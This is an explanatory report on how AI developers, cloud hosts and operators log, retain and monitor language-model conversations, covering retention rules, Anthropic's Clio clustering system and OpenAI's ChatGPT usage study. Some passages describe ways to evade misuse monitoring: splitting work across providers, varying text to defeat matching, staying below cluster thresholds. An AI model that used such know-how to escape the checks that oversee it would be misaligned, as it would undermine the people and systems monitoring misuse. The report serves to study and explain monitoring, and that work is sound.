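# How language models are used out of their operators' sight, and what monitoring and logging can show

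## What operators can see, and what their leaders have said about it

A large language model is a computer program, trained on large amounts of text, that answers written requests in writing. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general-purpose, so the same model can draft letters, write software, explain a blood test and play word games. The companies that train such models test them at length before release. How much a company knows about what people do with them afterwards depends on whether anyone keeps records, who keeps them, and whether anyone can read them.

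The uses of earlier kinds of AI were usually obvious. A bank that bought a model to predict loan defaults used it for that, because the model could do nothing else. Balayn, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework to Characterize Reporting on Generative AI Use*, contrast this with today's generative models, whose users can attempt anything they think of. They also warn against the usual shortcut of inferring uses from test scores. A high score on a mathematics benchmark (a standard set of test questions) shows that people could use a model for work involving mathematics, but not whether they do, or how well the model would handle the problems they actually bring. Finding that out requires looking at their requests.

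### The path of a request

A bank might build the assistant in its mobile app on Claude, Anthropic's model family. A customer who asks the assistant whether she can pay off her mortgage early is the end user, meaning the person (or the program acting for a person) whose request reaches the model. The bank is the operator, the organisation that makes the model available to users. Anthropic, which trained the model, is the developer. The bank may buy access from Anthropic directly or from a cloud host, a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft that runs a developer's model for its own customers.

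The question goes first to the bank's server, which adds the bank's standing instructions, perhaps the customer's loan agreement, and usually the earlier turns of the conversation. The server then sends all of this through an API, the interface that other companies' software uses to send requests to a model. It has to include the earlier turns because the model keeps nothing from one request to the next. Microsoft calls the models it hosts "stateless" in its privacy documentation. Any record of the exchange is stored in a company's database somewhere along the path.

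Each company on the path can store a log of requests and answers (the content) or of facts about them, such as time, account and length (the metadata). The bank can log the most, because it knows who the customer is, has the whole conversation, and may learn what she did next. The company running the model receives the same text under the bank's account, and learns who the customer is only if her identity is in the text or the bank passes it on. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes an optional feature, user profiles, that lets operators send metadata about their end customers. If a bank leaves it off, its customers' requests look to Anthropic like heavy use by a single customer.

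If the bank buys from a cloud host, the developer may receive no records of the bank's use. On Bedrock, the hosting service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the developer delivers its software and AWS copies it into accounts that AWS alone controls. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the developer cannot access those accounts, so it cannot see the logs, prompts or answers. Microsoft makes the same promise about the OpenAI models it hosts. On Google Cloud, Anthropic manages one version of Claude and Google manages another. The company that manages the version handles the data, so two banks using Claude there may leave their records with different companies.

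When a person uses ChatGPT or the Claude app, the developer is also the operator, so the same company can see both the conversation and whose account it came from.

Monitoring is separate from keeping logs. It means examining requests, answers or logs, by machine or by people, to learn what people use a model for or to find misuse. Classifiers do much of this work. They are programs, often language models themselves, that sort messages or conversations into categories. A classifier can check a request as it comes in without saving a copy.

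Microsoft uses algorithms to look for signs of abuse. When they find some, the system may select a sample of the customer's prompts and answers for review by a language model and then, if necessary, by Microsoft employees. For customers approved for "modified abuse monitoring", Microsoft stores nothing for human review, though the automatic check may continue. Investigators therefore can't go back and review these customers' earlier prompts and answers. If they learn in March of a fraud that began in January, they have at most the classifier's past results, which won't help if the classifier wasn't checking for that kind of fraud in January.

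### Who keeps what, and for how long

Consumer apps ordinarily keep a chat until the user deletes it, but companies may keep some data longer. Anthropic may keep chats in de-identified form for up to five years if the user lets it train models on them. If its safety systems flag a chat, it may keep the text for two years and the classifier's scores for seven, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. Google keeps chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account, even if the user deletes the history. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* advises people not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. A "temporary" chat in ChatGPT doesn't appear in the user's history unless the user saves it, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes, according to its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.

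Safety is only one reason for keeping consumer chats. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared the privacy policies of six large American developers as of May 2025. All six appeared to train models on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. The policies show what the companies reserve the right to do, which may be more than they do in practice.

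Business subscriptions give customers much of this control. OpenAI lets organisations on its Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare plans decide how long to keep their data, and Google gives Workspace administrators a similar choice for Gemini. Employers can also see how their staff use these services. OpenAI holds compliance logs for 30 days for enterprise customers to download, and advises those who want a longer record to keep their own copies. An employer may therefore still have a record of an employee's conversation after the developer has deleted its copy.

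When software reaches a model through the API, the common retention limit is 30 days. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which include prompts, answers and classifier outputs, for up to 30 days unless the law or the prevention of harm requires longer. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company deletes API content within 30 days. According to its newer developer documentation, it keeps no conversation content by default, except for certain models. Both can be true if 30 days is a maximum, but they leave an operator unsure whether yesterday's prompts are still stored.

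Zero data retention, or ZDR, is an arrangement under which a company does not store prompts and answers once it has processed a request, subject to stated exceptions. Customers have to apply for it. The exceptions are of several kinds:

- Anthropic may keep flagged content for up to two years even under ZDR, and Anthropic also keeps the classifiers' results.
- OpenAI retains images that a classifier marks as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law obliges it to report them, as OpenAI notes in its statement on ZDR.
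- Some features cannot work without storage. Anthropic's batch service, which collects many requests and answers them later, holds data for 29 days, and a ZDR customer who uses it steps outside the arrangement for that data.
- A developer can exclude a model. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention for a group of models that includes Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, while OpenAI has been testing a way to look for misuse without keeping the data, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported.

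Google Cloud customers must take several steps to get zero data retention, and a customer who misses one leaves a record without meaning to. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* lists the steps, which include switching off a cache that can hold derived data on disk for up to a day and changing a storage option that is on by default. Customers must also do without answers drawn from Google Search, because Google stores those queries for up to three days and offers no way to prevent it.

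Cloud hosts have their own rules for finding abuse. Google Cloud ordinarily logs prompts only when a classifier detects something suspicious, and then keeps them for up to 90 days. This applies only to customers on its standard terms, since those who have signed a master agreement are exempt by default. AWS's practice varies by model. According to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps only flagged traffic for most of the OpenAI models it hosts but all traffic for Claude Fable 5, in both cases for up to 30 days.

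The companies' accounts also conflict on whether Anthropic can read what customers send to Claude Fable 5 through a host. Anthropic and AWS both say the retained data stays in the host's environment. AWS's *Data retention* still lists a setting that permits sharing content with developers, but marks it as a legacy option under which AWS shares nothing today. According to Google Cloud's page on abuse monitoring, as it stood in August 2026, customers of the same model had to let Google share the data with Anthropic. The companies probably planned to share the data at first and then changed their plans, and Google had not updated its page. If so, a customer who read only that page would have been misled about who could see its prompts.

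Channel by channel, the usual terms in 2026 were these:

| Channel | Who holds content | Who holds metadata | Usual retention | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat app | The developer | The developer | OpenAI and Anthropic: until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days. Google: 18 months by default, 72 hours if the user turns activity off | The user; the developer's reviewers, including contractors at Google |
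| Business subscription | The developer, on the customer's behalf | The developer and the customer | The customer decides on OpenAI's Enterprise plan and in Google Workspace | The customer's users and administrators; the developer, to enforce its usage policy |
| API | The developer; the operator, if it keeps a copy | The developer and the operator | Up to 30 days at OpenAI and Anthropic, longer for flagged content | The operator; the developer's classifiers and safety staff |
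| Cloud host | The host, or nobody where the model and settings allow zero retention | The host and the operator | AWS: none to 30 days. Google Cloud: up to 90 days for suspicious prompts | The operator; the host's authorised staff, mainly for flagged content |
| ZDR | The operator, if it keeps a copy | The developer, including classifier results at Anthropic; the operator | None once the answer has gone out, apart from the exceptions | The operator; the developer's staff for the exceptions only |
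| Customer's own hardware | The customer | The customer | The customer decides | The customer |

### Three gaps

Several things can keep a developer from knowing what people do with its model, and each needs a different remedy.

Sometimes no record of use exists, and nobody can recover one later. A company can only decide beforehand to keep one, if it has the chance at all. Prompts from a zero-data-retention (ZDR) customer are not kept after the answer is sent, and ordinary API logs are deleted after a month. The extreme case is the open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters so that anyone can run it on their own machines. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, thought it infeasible to report on such use. But they expected most people to use even these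 models through a cloud service, since running them takes hardware and skill. In that case, the service may well have a record.

In the second kind of ignorance, another company holds the record. Anthropic cannot open AWS's logs, and neither of them can open the bank's. Someone could in principle get the information through a contract, a request or a legal order, but they must first know it exists. A careful fraudster can exploit this by running part of the work through ChatGPT, part through an OpenAI model on Microsoft's cloud and the rest through a model on a laptop. OpenAI then holds one fragment, Microsoft may hold another, and neither fragment will necessarily look suspicious.

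Consumer apps present the opposite difficulty. The developer has the conversations but cannot practicably read them, partly because there are too many and partly because users did not expect other people to read them. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that examining every interaction would be too expensive, but argued that a small sample is enough to estimate how common something is. For example, if 5 per cent of conversations concern health, a random sample of 10,000 will put the estimate within about half a percentage point of the true figure. They proposed that classifiers sort the sample by topic and that people with the right training judge what remains, since a machine can identify a conversation about divorce law more easily than it can judge whether the advice was correct.

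Sampling usually misses rare uses, including many that worry safety teams. A use that occurs once in a million conversations has about a 1 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of 10,000. An analyst would need to sample about 700,000 conversations for an even chance of finding one example. To find such cases, a company has to run classifiers over every conversation, and classifiers mostly find what they were built to find. A company can therefore know quite precisely what share of its users want help with essays and still miss a user who is planning a crime.

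### What the companies have said

On 12 December 2024 Anthropic published *Clio*, a post introducing its system for summarising usage in aggregate, since renamed Anthropic Insights. Anthropic wrote that it had so far had "little insight" into exactly how people used language models, and that the scale and diversity of what the models can do made understanding their uses "very difficult". It named privacy as a further obstacle. Anthropic was admitting that it did not know how its own consumer app was used in aggregate, even though it held the conversations.

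Anthropic had a reason to overstate its earlier ignorance, because it was presenting a remedy that looked better the less the company had known. But few companies volunteer that they do not know what their customers do with the product, and the outside evidence points the same way. Balayn and colleagues reviewed 111 public documents from the major developers, from marketing material to technical reports. The documents covered potential uses more often than actual ones, rarely covered where or when people used the models, and were often vague about methods. This is evidence only about what companies publish, and they may know more. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that the debate over AI's harms was taking place in a "data vacuum" was also about what the public could learn.

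In a footnote to the same post, Anthropic wrote that for safety investigations it also ran the system on part of the traffic through its own API, but excluded certain accounts, among them trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements. It did not say there how much of its traffic those accounts made up. Better analysis would not let Anthropic examine this traffic, because the exclusion follows from the contracts.

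Developers can also fail to foresee how their systems will be used. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the United Nations Security Council on 18 July 2023 that once companies deploy AI systems, "people can identify new uses for them unanticipated by their developers". He thought many of these uses would be good and some could be misuses. The text he posted, *AI Safety and Corporate Power* (2023), differs from the spoken version by about twenty words, but the United Nations summary of the meeting records the same point. Clark spoke of AI systems in general and gave no example of a use that Anthropic had failed to anticipate.

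Just before that remark, Clark compared AI companies to people building engines without understanding the science of combustion. The comparison is about how a model works inside, which is a separate problem from knowing how people use it. An engineer could fully understand the model's inner workings and still not know what the bank's customers were asking. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a preview of the model GPT-6 Astra that "no one fully understands the consequences of this", as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported. He was also addressing a separate problem, the effects of very capable AI, rather than whether OpenAI knows what people use its models for.

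Anthropic's 2024 post comes closer to a concrete example of Clark's point. Before releasing a feature that lets Claude operate a computer, the company ran a wide range of safety tests. During the release, it used Clio to look for capabilities and harms that the tests might have missed, which suggests it did not believe it had foreseen all the ways the feature would be used.

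## Anthropic Insights: studying conversations that nobody reads

Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio, uses a language model to read consumer conversations. Claude summarises each conversation in a sentence or two, software groups similar summaries into clusters, and researchers see each cluster's description and size but not the conversations.

The method doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which uses to look for, so it can find uses that the company had not thought of. In a sample of a million conversations from October 2024, Anthropic found that web and mobile app development was the largest category, at just over 10 per cent. The same analysis produced thousands of small clusters, including dream interpretation, traffic modelling, and requests for Claude to run tabletop role-playing games.

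### From a conversation to a cluster

Ellen Marsh, an invented user, owns a bakery in Whitby. Her landlord wants to raise the shop's rent by 30 per cent. She pastes his letter into the Claude app and asks for a firm but polite reply, then for a shorter version. Finally, she asks for a rhyme for her nephew's birthday card. The rest of this example follows the steps and settings that Anthropic published in 2024, when the system ran on older Claude models.

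An analysis starts with a random sample, which Anthropic has drawn in two ways. One is to sample whole conversations, which gives each the same chance of selection. The other is to sample Claude's answers and then keep one copy of each conversation, which favours long conversations. Ellen's conversation contains three answers, so the second method would be about three times as likely to select it as a conversation with only one.

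The system then records a fixed set of attributes, which Anthropic calls facets, for each conversation in the sample. Some, such as the number of turns, can be computed without a model. Claude fills in the others, some of which have short answers, such as the language. The most important facet is what the user wanted overall, which Claude must describe in at most two sentences, without names, places or other proper nouns. For Ellen, it might write that the user wanted a reply to a landlord disputing a rent increase on a small shop. That summary omits her name and town, and probably the birthday rhyme too.

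A second model turns that summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Anthropic used a model that produces 768 numbers, which work like map coordinates in 768 dimensions instead of two. Sentences with similar meanings get similar coordinates even when they share few words, so Ellen's summary is close to one about contesting a higher lease payment and far from one about sourdough.

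The system groups these positions using k-means, a standard method in which the analyst chooses the number of clusters, k. It places k centres among the points, assigns each summary to the nearest centre, then moves each centre to the average position of its members. It repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. This reduces the sum of ‖x − m‖² over all the summaries, where x is a summary's position and m is the centre of its cluster. Every summary ends up in exactly one cluster, even if it fits none of them well. Anthropic does not publish its values of k, because people planning coordinated misuse could use them to work out how much traffic they could send without forming their own cluster.

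To name a cluster, Claude reads 50 summaries drawn at random from inside it and 50 from just outside it. It then writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words that sets the cluster apart from its neighbours. Ellen's cluster might be named "Draft letters to landlords about rent and repairs".

The system drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. It counts accounts as well as conversations because one person could have hundreds of conversations about the same private matter. Claude then rates each remaining name and description for privacy, from 1 (could identify a person or a handful of people) to 5 (no identifying details), and the system removes those that fail. A cluster about bakeries in Whitby would fail. The scale measures whether readers could identify someone, regardless of how sensitive the subject is. One of the examples in Claude's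 instructions, a discussion of a user's severe suicidal thoughts, rates a 5.

Finally, Claude sorts the clusters into broader categories, and the analyst explores them as a map or a tree. She might see that 2,000 conversations were about letters to landlords, a tenth of them in Spanish, but she cannot open Ellen's conversation. Anthropic estimated the cost of analysing 100,000 conversations at $48.81, about a twentieth of a cent each.

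### The 2024 tests

To check the summaries, Anthropic had people read 200 real conversations, half chosen at random and half flagged by its safety tools. The readers judged 96 per cent of Claude's summaries accurate. The summaries were weakest for long conversations on several subjects, where Claude sometimes left out requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. Reviewers also checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to clusters. On average, about 3 per cent of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

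The system's headline accuracy figure, 94 per cent, comes from a test on synthetic conversations whose topics Anthropic already knew. Staff chose 20 broad topics, such as financial planning and theological questions. Claude divided these into narrower topics and wrote 19,476 conversations about them in 15 languages. The system summarised and clustered the conversations without seeing the 20 topics. Claude then matched each cluster to one of the 20, which put 94 per cent of the conversations under the right topic. Random guessing would have been right 5 per cent of the time. Accuracy stayed above 92 per cent in every language.

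On another 19,488 synthetic conversations, all about harmful or unethical subjects, accuracy fell to 84 per cent across 18 topics. The drop matters, whatever its cause, because harmful conversations are the ones a safety team most needs to sort correctly. Anthropic thought it was partly due to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which probably worsened both the test conversations and the sorting. Some topics also overlapped, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice.

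Real conversations are likely to be harder to sort than either test set. Claude models wrote the test conversations, each to fit a single topic, and also sorted them, with the list of correct topics available for the final step. When Anthropic had the system create its own broad categories, most were sensible, but a large share of the questions about geopolitics ended up under a heading about explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology. The 94 per cent result is good evidence that the system can show roughly what people talk about.

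To test privacy protection, Anthropic had Claude check a sample of 5,000 conversations for identifying details at successive stages of processing. (A list of samples in the same paper gives 25,000 for this test.) Claude found such details in about 10 per cent of the raw conversations, about 1.5 per cent of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. The automated checker was right on 98 per cent of 1,237 test examples, about half of which contained made-up private details.

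That result covers only 50 descriptions if the 5,000 conversations were grouped at the rate Anthropic assumed in its cost estimate, 100 to a cluster. With no failures among 50, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent. Anthropic also offered no mathematical guarantee of privacy. The best-known kind, differential privacy, limits how much any one person's data can change the output, and Anthropic thought it difficult to apply to rich written descriptions. *Urania* (2025) proposes a similar system with such a guarantee, which does not depend on a language model leaving out private details.

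### Misuse, and mistakes in the safety classifiers

Anthropic uses a different version of the system for safety work, without the minimum cluster size or the final privacy check. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, a small number of authorised staff can link this version's results to individual accounts. If a cluster looks suspicious, designated staff can open the flagged conversations in it, so the promise that nobody reads Ellen's conversation applies only to research.

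Clustering is especially good at exposing misuse spread across many accounts. In one large cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but Anthropic's investigators concluded that the accounts were automated and coordinated, and removed them. In another cluster, accounts used the same elaborate prompt structure to get sexually explicit role-play. Unusual traffic from several other accounts came from people reselling access to Claude. Some of these operators had varied their text enough to defeat a simple search for matching wording.

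Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations about American politics, then clustered them. Most of the election-related activity it removed as a result was ordinary campaigning that its policies prohibited, such as writing campaign material. Anthropic acknowledged that the system cannot show that a kind of misuse is absent and is no use for finding a single extreme case.

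The company also used the system to look for mistakes in its safety classifiers. Claude rated each of 500,000 sampled conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. Staff then compared the average rating in each cluster with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71 (1 would be perfect). Clusters where they disagreed indicated possible classifier errors.

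Some of the false alarms were about job applications, possibly because CVs are full of personal details and the classifiers were looking for people tracking others. Programming questions that touched on security and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures also triggered false alarms. But the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60 per cent of the conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored, extremely violent and sexual novel, and only 31 per cent in one about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes.

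For this comparison Anthropic treated Claude's ratings as the truth, citing their rank correlation of 0.84 with human ratings on the 200 conversations that people had read. That correlation is high enough for the ratings to suggest where to look. Few people would dispute that discussing a paladin's hit points is harmless, but the 31 per cent is harder to interpret, since some of the unflagged role-play may have been within the rules. Even where a classifier missed something, Claude may have refused the request.

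### Three outside teams

Until 2026, Anthropic's own researchers chose the research questions. That spring, the company let three outside teams choose them: university labs at Stanford and Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic (2026) believes theirs were the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data.

Each team's results came from a separate sample of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. METR's sample came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and included only people who had agreed to let the company use their data to improve its models. The pilot covered only personal accounts and excluded business subscriptions and the API, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). None of the studies would include, for example, a bank's customers asking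 its Claude-based assistant about mortgages.

The teams wrote the questions, but Anthropic ran the system and read every cluster description before passing it on. The contracts allowed it to review only for users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. The teams could publish findings that embarrassed the company, but they still depended on it. Anthropic picked partners it already knew, helped them phrase their questions, paid for the runs and had the final say over which data to share.

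The company altered or removed a small part of each team's results:

| Team | Subject | Conversations from | Clusters redacted or removed | Share of conversations in them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | How people and AI work together | Claude.ai | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | How people feel while using Claude | Claude.ai | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | How much time coding agents save | Claude Code | 1.8% | 2.96% |

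These percentages cover only the open-ended clusters and exclude one Oxford question. Anthropic withheld all of that question's results because it strongly suspected that poor phrasing had made the descriptions misleading. It also wrote that it redacted descriptions of how people got around its safeguards but shared most descriptions of what they had tried to do.

In November the Stanford team published its full findings in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The team had Claude judge how much a mistake would matter in each conversation. Of the conversations Claude could assess, 44 per cent involved consequential work, which affects other people or is hard to undo. Ellen's letter to her landlord would probably qualify. Another 12 per cent were high-stakes, meaning an error could have severe consequences. Together the two groups appear to make up about 37 per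 cent of all conversations, because 34 per cent of conversations contained no task to assess. Anthropic's announcement described them as over half of Claude conversations, which seems to count only those Claude could assess.

Shao and colleagues also found that the user led the work, with Claude assisting, in 72 per cent of conversations. Claude did most or all of the work in 18 per cent of conversations overall, and in 59 per cent of those about making presentations. About half of all conversations contained some friction, which the team defined as anything that slowed the user down. The most common cause was a vague request that Claude misread. Users usually tried to fix the problem, and correcting the misunderstanding worked better than rewording the request.

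METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time. The team compared the actual length of tasks with Claude's estimates of how long they would have taken without AI. Anthropic reported that Claude's estimates correlated with completion times from an earlier study of developers. The correlation shows that Claude can distinguish long tasks from short ones, but its estimates could still be consistently too high, which would exaggerate the time saved.

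The Oxford team found that users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm, and to push back when it refused or disagreed. This does not show which side influenced the other. Claude also described both sides, so it may have tended to describe everyone in a friendly exchange as friendly.

### An attempt to identify users

Anthropic published the aggregate data from all three studies in August 2026. Before that, it gave the clusters to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks to try to identify users. It also gave them its threat model, a document that sets out which attackers a system should withstand and what counts as a successful attack.

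The attacker in the document is a competent, determined outsider who knows how the system works. This person has everything Anthropic publishes about it, anything else the public could find, and the most capable AI models available. An attack succeeds if it links an identifiable person to their use of Claude or reveals something sensitive about them. It also succeeds if it exposes a small group or reveals an organisation's private plans. For example, someone who knows Ellen and has read about her rent dispute in a local newspaper should not be able to learn from the data that she asked Claude for help.

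Anthropic decided that some disclosures were not violations in themselves. For example, it might publish a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70 per cent of users showed low frustration and 29 per cent medium. The system would hide the remaining category because it is too small, but anyone could work out that one user was highly frustrated. Anthropic treats this as a harm only if it helps someone identify that user or learn something else covered by the threat model.

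The Imperial team identified nobody and found no violation of the threat model. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source software project, because the description had kept distinctive phrasing from the project. Anthropic did not count this as a violation, since many unrelated people used the project, but it plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster and to try the same linking method on future data before release.

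Two weeks of failed attempts by specialists is better evidence than an automated checker's score. But the specialists tested only the published descriptions, which Anthropic's staff had already reviewed, and not how the company handles conversations internally. The threat model also excludes attacks that plant conversations in the data as impractical. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) dispute this in *CLIOPATRA*, where they extracted medical details from synthetic chats in their own copy of the system.

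### When a cluster misleads

Anthropic's guidance for the outside teams explains how the results can mislead, and much of it concerns the questions put to Claude. Claude will answer almost any question about a conversation, even if the conversation doesn't contain the answer. Anthropic gives the example of asking about users' attitudes to running. If a user wanted book recommendations, Claude might conclude that the person dislikes running and prefers to sit still.

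The same thing happens when a question requires Claude to name a problem. If a researcher asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation and doesn't allow "nothing" as an answer, Claude will find some fault in the conversation about Ellen's letter, perhaps that it never suggested a solicitor. Thousands of such minor complaints can form clusters that make serious problems look common. Anthropic advises researchers to include a "nothing notable" option, or to use a separate classifier first and cluster only the conversations it flags.

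The naming step can make matters worse. Its instructions slightly favour names that clearly describe harmful behaviour, which helps a safety team but lowers precision, the share of flagged items that are correctly flagged. Claude also tends to describe faults in strong words. In Anthropic's examples, ordinary legal guidance becomes "uncredentialed legal advice", and a correct answer given without hedging becomes "overconfidence". Since names tend to reflect the most worrying conversations in a cluster, Ellen's conversation could get a much harsher label than its contents justify.

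Some errors affect even simple questions about which topics people discuss. In the 2024 review, about 3 per cent of conversations were in clusters that did not clearly describe them. Anthropic also estimates that about 10 per cent of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics, but each conversation can go into only one cluster. A birthday rhyme requested at the end of a longer task is not counted, so if many people make small requests like this, that use will look rarer than it is.

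The sizes of open-ended clusters are also unreliable. Claude may describe the same request in different words, which splits one topic between clusters, and two runs on the same data will produce different clusters. Anthropic advises researchers who want to know how common something is to have Claude sort conversations into fixed categories, and to use the open-ended clusters to understand what each category contains.

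But fixed categories do not guarantee correct answers. The 2024 accuracy figures apply only to questions about topics, and Anthropic tells researchers not to cite them for questions about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions. Researchers therefore cannot cite them to support most of what the Oxford team studied, or Stanford's findings about friction and who led the work.

Shao and colleagues at Stanford therefore checked Claude's labels against their own. For each question, they labelled ten conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with AI models. Claude agreed with them only 56 per cent of the time at first, so they rewrote the questions until it matched them on every conversation. But they had fitted the questions to those ten conversations, and did not report a further accuracy test on new ones. Even if Claude had labelled ten new conversations correctly, its error rate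 could still be about a quarter.

They then ran the questions on 10,000 WildChat conversations to see whether the answers spread across the categories. They widened three rating scales from five points to six because Claude kept choosing the middle one. This was sensible, but well-spread answers can still be wrong. In a 2025 study of about 4.5 million Claude.ai conversations, Anthropic had set a lower target, revising its definitions on WildChat until people and Claude agreed more than 80 per cent of the time.

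A researcher who doubts a category would normally open 20 of its conversations and check whether they belong. Nobody outside Anthropic may do that here, and Anthropic's own researchers normally see only the clusters. If a badly worded question wrongly puts Ellen among users who were angry with Claude, the output still gives a plausible description and a precise percentage, with nothing to reveal the mistake. Running more conversations through the system doesn't help, because Claude will misread the new ones in the same way.

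Anthropic's own researchers revise their questions many times over several weeks. The outside teams could not, because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They worked out their questions on WildChat, a public dataset, instead. Its conversations are more casual and creative than those people have with Claude, and some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude conversations.

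Anthropic could have a few authorised staff read a small sample of real conversations for each new question, as its reviewers did in 2024, and give the outside researchers only the error rate. The pilot was already slow and expensive, and this would add more time and expense. Strangers would also read some users' conversations, which the system exists to avoid.

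## OpenAI's ChatGPT study and an outside check on company figures

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study of its own users, relied on categories chosen in advance. Language models sorted more than a million messages by topic, purpose and other attributes, and none of the researchers read the messages. Because the categories stayed the same from month to month, the study could follow changes over time, which is hard to do with clusters that differ on each run. However, a use nobody had listed would be counted under "other" and would not show up separately.

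### From a message to a percentage

The main sample runs from 15 May 2024 to 26 June 2025. OpenAI drew about 1.1 million conversations at random from its consumer plans, then picked one user message from each. Suppose Ellen Marsh, the baker with the rent dispute, had sent her three messages to ChatGPT instead of Claude. If OpenAI had drawn her conversation, each message would have had a one-in-three chance of selection. OpenAI's system would therefore sometimes count the birthday rhyme, which Anthropic's would probably miss.

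The sample gives little weight to long conversations, because an exchange of forty messages contributes one message, the same as a single question. The authors weighted the sample to match the number of messages sent each day, but this does not correct for conversation length. Their "shares of messages" are therefore closer to shares of conversations. David Deming, a Harvard economist and one of the authors, wrote in his newsletter, forklightning, that many people use ChatGPT in one never-ending conversation. Such people can contribute only one message each to the sample, however much they write.

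Before any sorting, an internal tool called Privacy Filter, which is also based on a language model, removes personal details such as the landlord's name. The classifiers then read the chosen message together with up to ten earlier ones, since "make it shorter" means little alone. There are five classifiers:

- Work: whether the message is likely to be part of someone's job.
- Intent: whether the user is asking for information or advice, wants ChatGPT to do something (such as write an email), or is only expressing a thought or feeling.
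- Topic: one of 24 narrow categories, which the authors combine into seven broad ones.
- Work activity: one of 332 activities from O*NET, a database of what jobs involve that the US Department of Labor supports, or "ambiguous".
- Quality: whether the user's next message suggests satisfaction or dissatisfaction, or gives no clue.

Ellen's first message would probably be classified as "work", "doing" and "writing". The quality classifier would be more likely to mislabel it, because her request for a shorter version could be a complaint or just the next step in a job that was going well.

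The authors also wanted to compare occupations among about 130,000 users. An outside vendor supplied employment and education data from public sources, and the two sides combined their records in a "data clean room", where neither could view the other's. Six of the authors and the data partner had to approve each query that used the employment data. The clean room released no figure for a group of fewer than 100 users. If the sample had contained 99 anaesthetists, they would have appeared only in a broader group, such as medical professionals.

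These separate samples probably explain why reports give different sizes for the study. The paper's findings on topics and intent come from the 1.1 million conversations. OpenAI's announcement of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, gives a figure of 1.5 million conversations without explaining it. That figure probably refers to another sample described in the paper, 1.58 million messages from the smaller group of 130,000 users. If so, it is a count of messages and the wrong figure to cite for the main results.

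### How far people agree with the classifiers, and with each other

*How People Use ChatGPT* tests its classifiers by comparing their answers with human labels on conversations from WildChat, the public dataset that the outside teams at Anthropic also used. It reports that the model's guesses correlate highly with people's. But the people often disagreed among themselves. According to a critical blog post of the same title by Thoughtful Technologist, the test covered only 149 conversations. Agreement between the human labellers, measured by a statistic called kappa, was 0.46 for topic and 0.13 for quality.

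Kappa measures agreement between two people, corrected for chance. It equals (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the share of items on which they agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. If chance alone would produce agreement on 30 per cent of messages, a kappa of 0.46 means that the labellers agreed on about 62 per cent, and a kappa of 0.13 means they agreed on about 39 per cent.

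A gap of two or three percentage points between topics therefore means little. Large changes over time are more reliable, as long as the classifier makes the same mistakes every month. The quality results are weak. The paper found that by July 2025 satisfied users were more than four times as common as dissatisfied ones, but it is unclear what the classifier is measuring if people can barely agree on what counts as satisfied. The satisfaction classifier is also the only one whose instructions OpenAI keeps secret. Outsiders can try the other four and inspect the labels that OpenAI's classifiers gave to 100,000 public WildChat messages.

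The blogger ran the work classifier on an invented conversation about work that ended with a casual remark, and the classifier labeled it "not work". This matters less than the post suggests, because the study picks a message at random and does not judge a whole conversation by its last line. But it means that the study counts some remarks made during work as leisure.

### The results

By July 2025 about 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week. Non-work messages rose from 53 per cent of the total in June 2024 to 73 per cent a year later. Work messages grew more slowly, from about 213 million a day to 716 million.

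Practical guidance, which includes how-to advice and tutoring, was the largest topic, at about 29 per cent of messages. Tutoring alone made up a tenth of all messages. Writing and seeking information had about 24 per cent each. Among work messages, writing was well ahead of every other topic, at 40 per cent. About two-thirds of writing requests were to edit, translate or otherwise change text the user had supplied. Over the whole period, 49 per cent of messages were classed as asking, 40 per cent as doing and 11 per cent as expressing.

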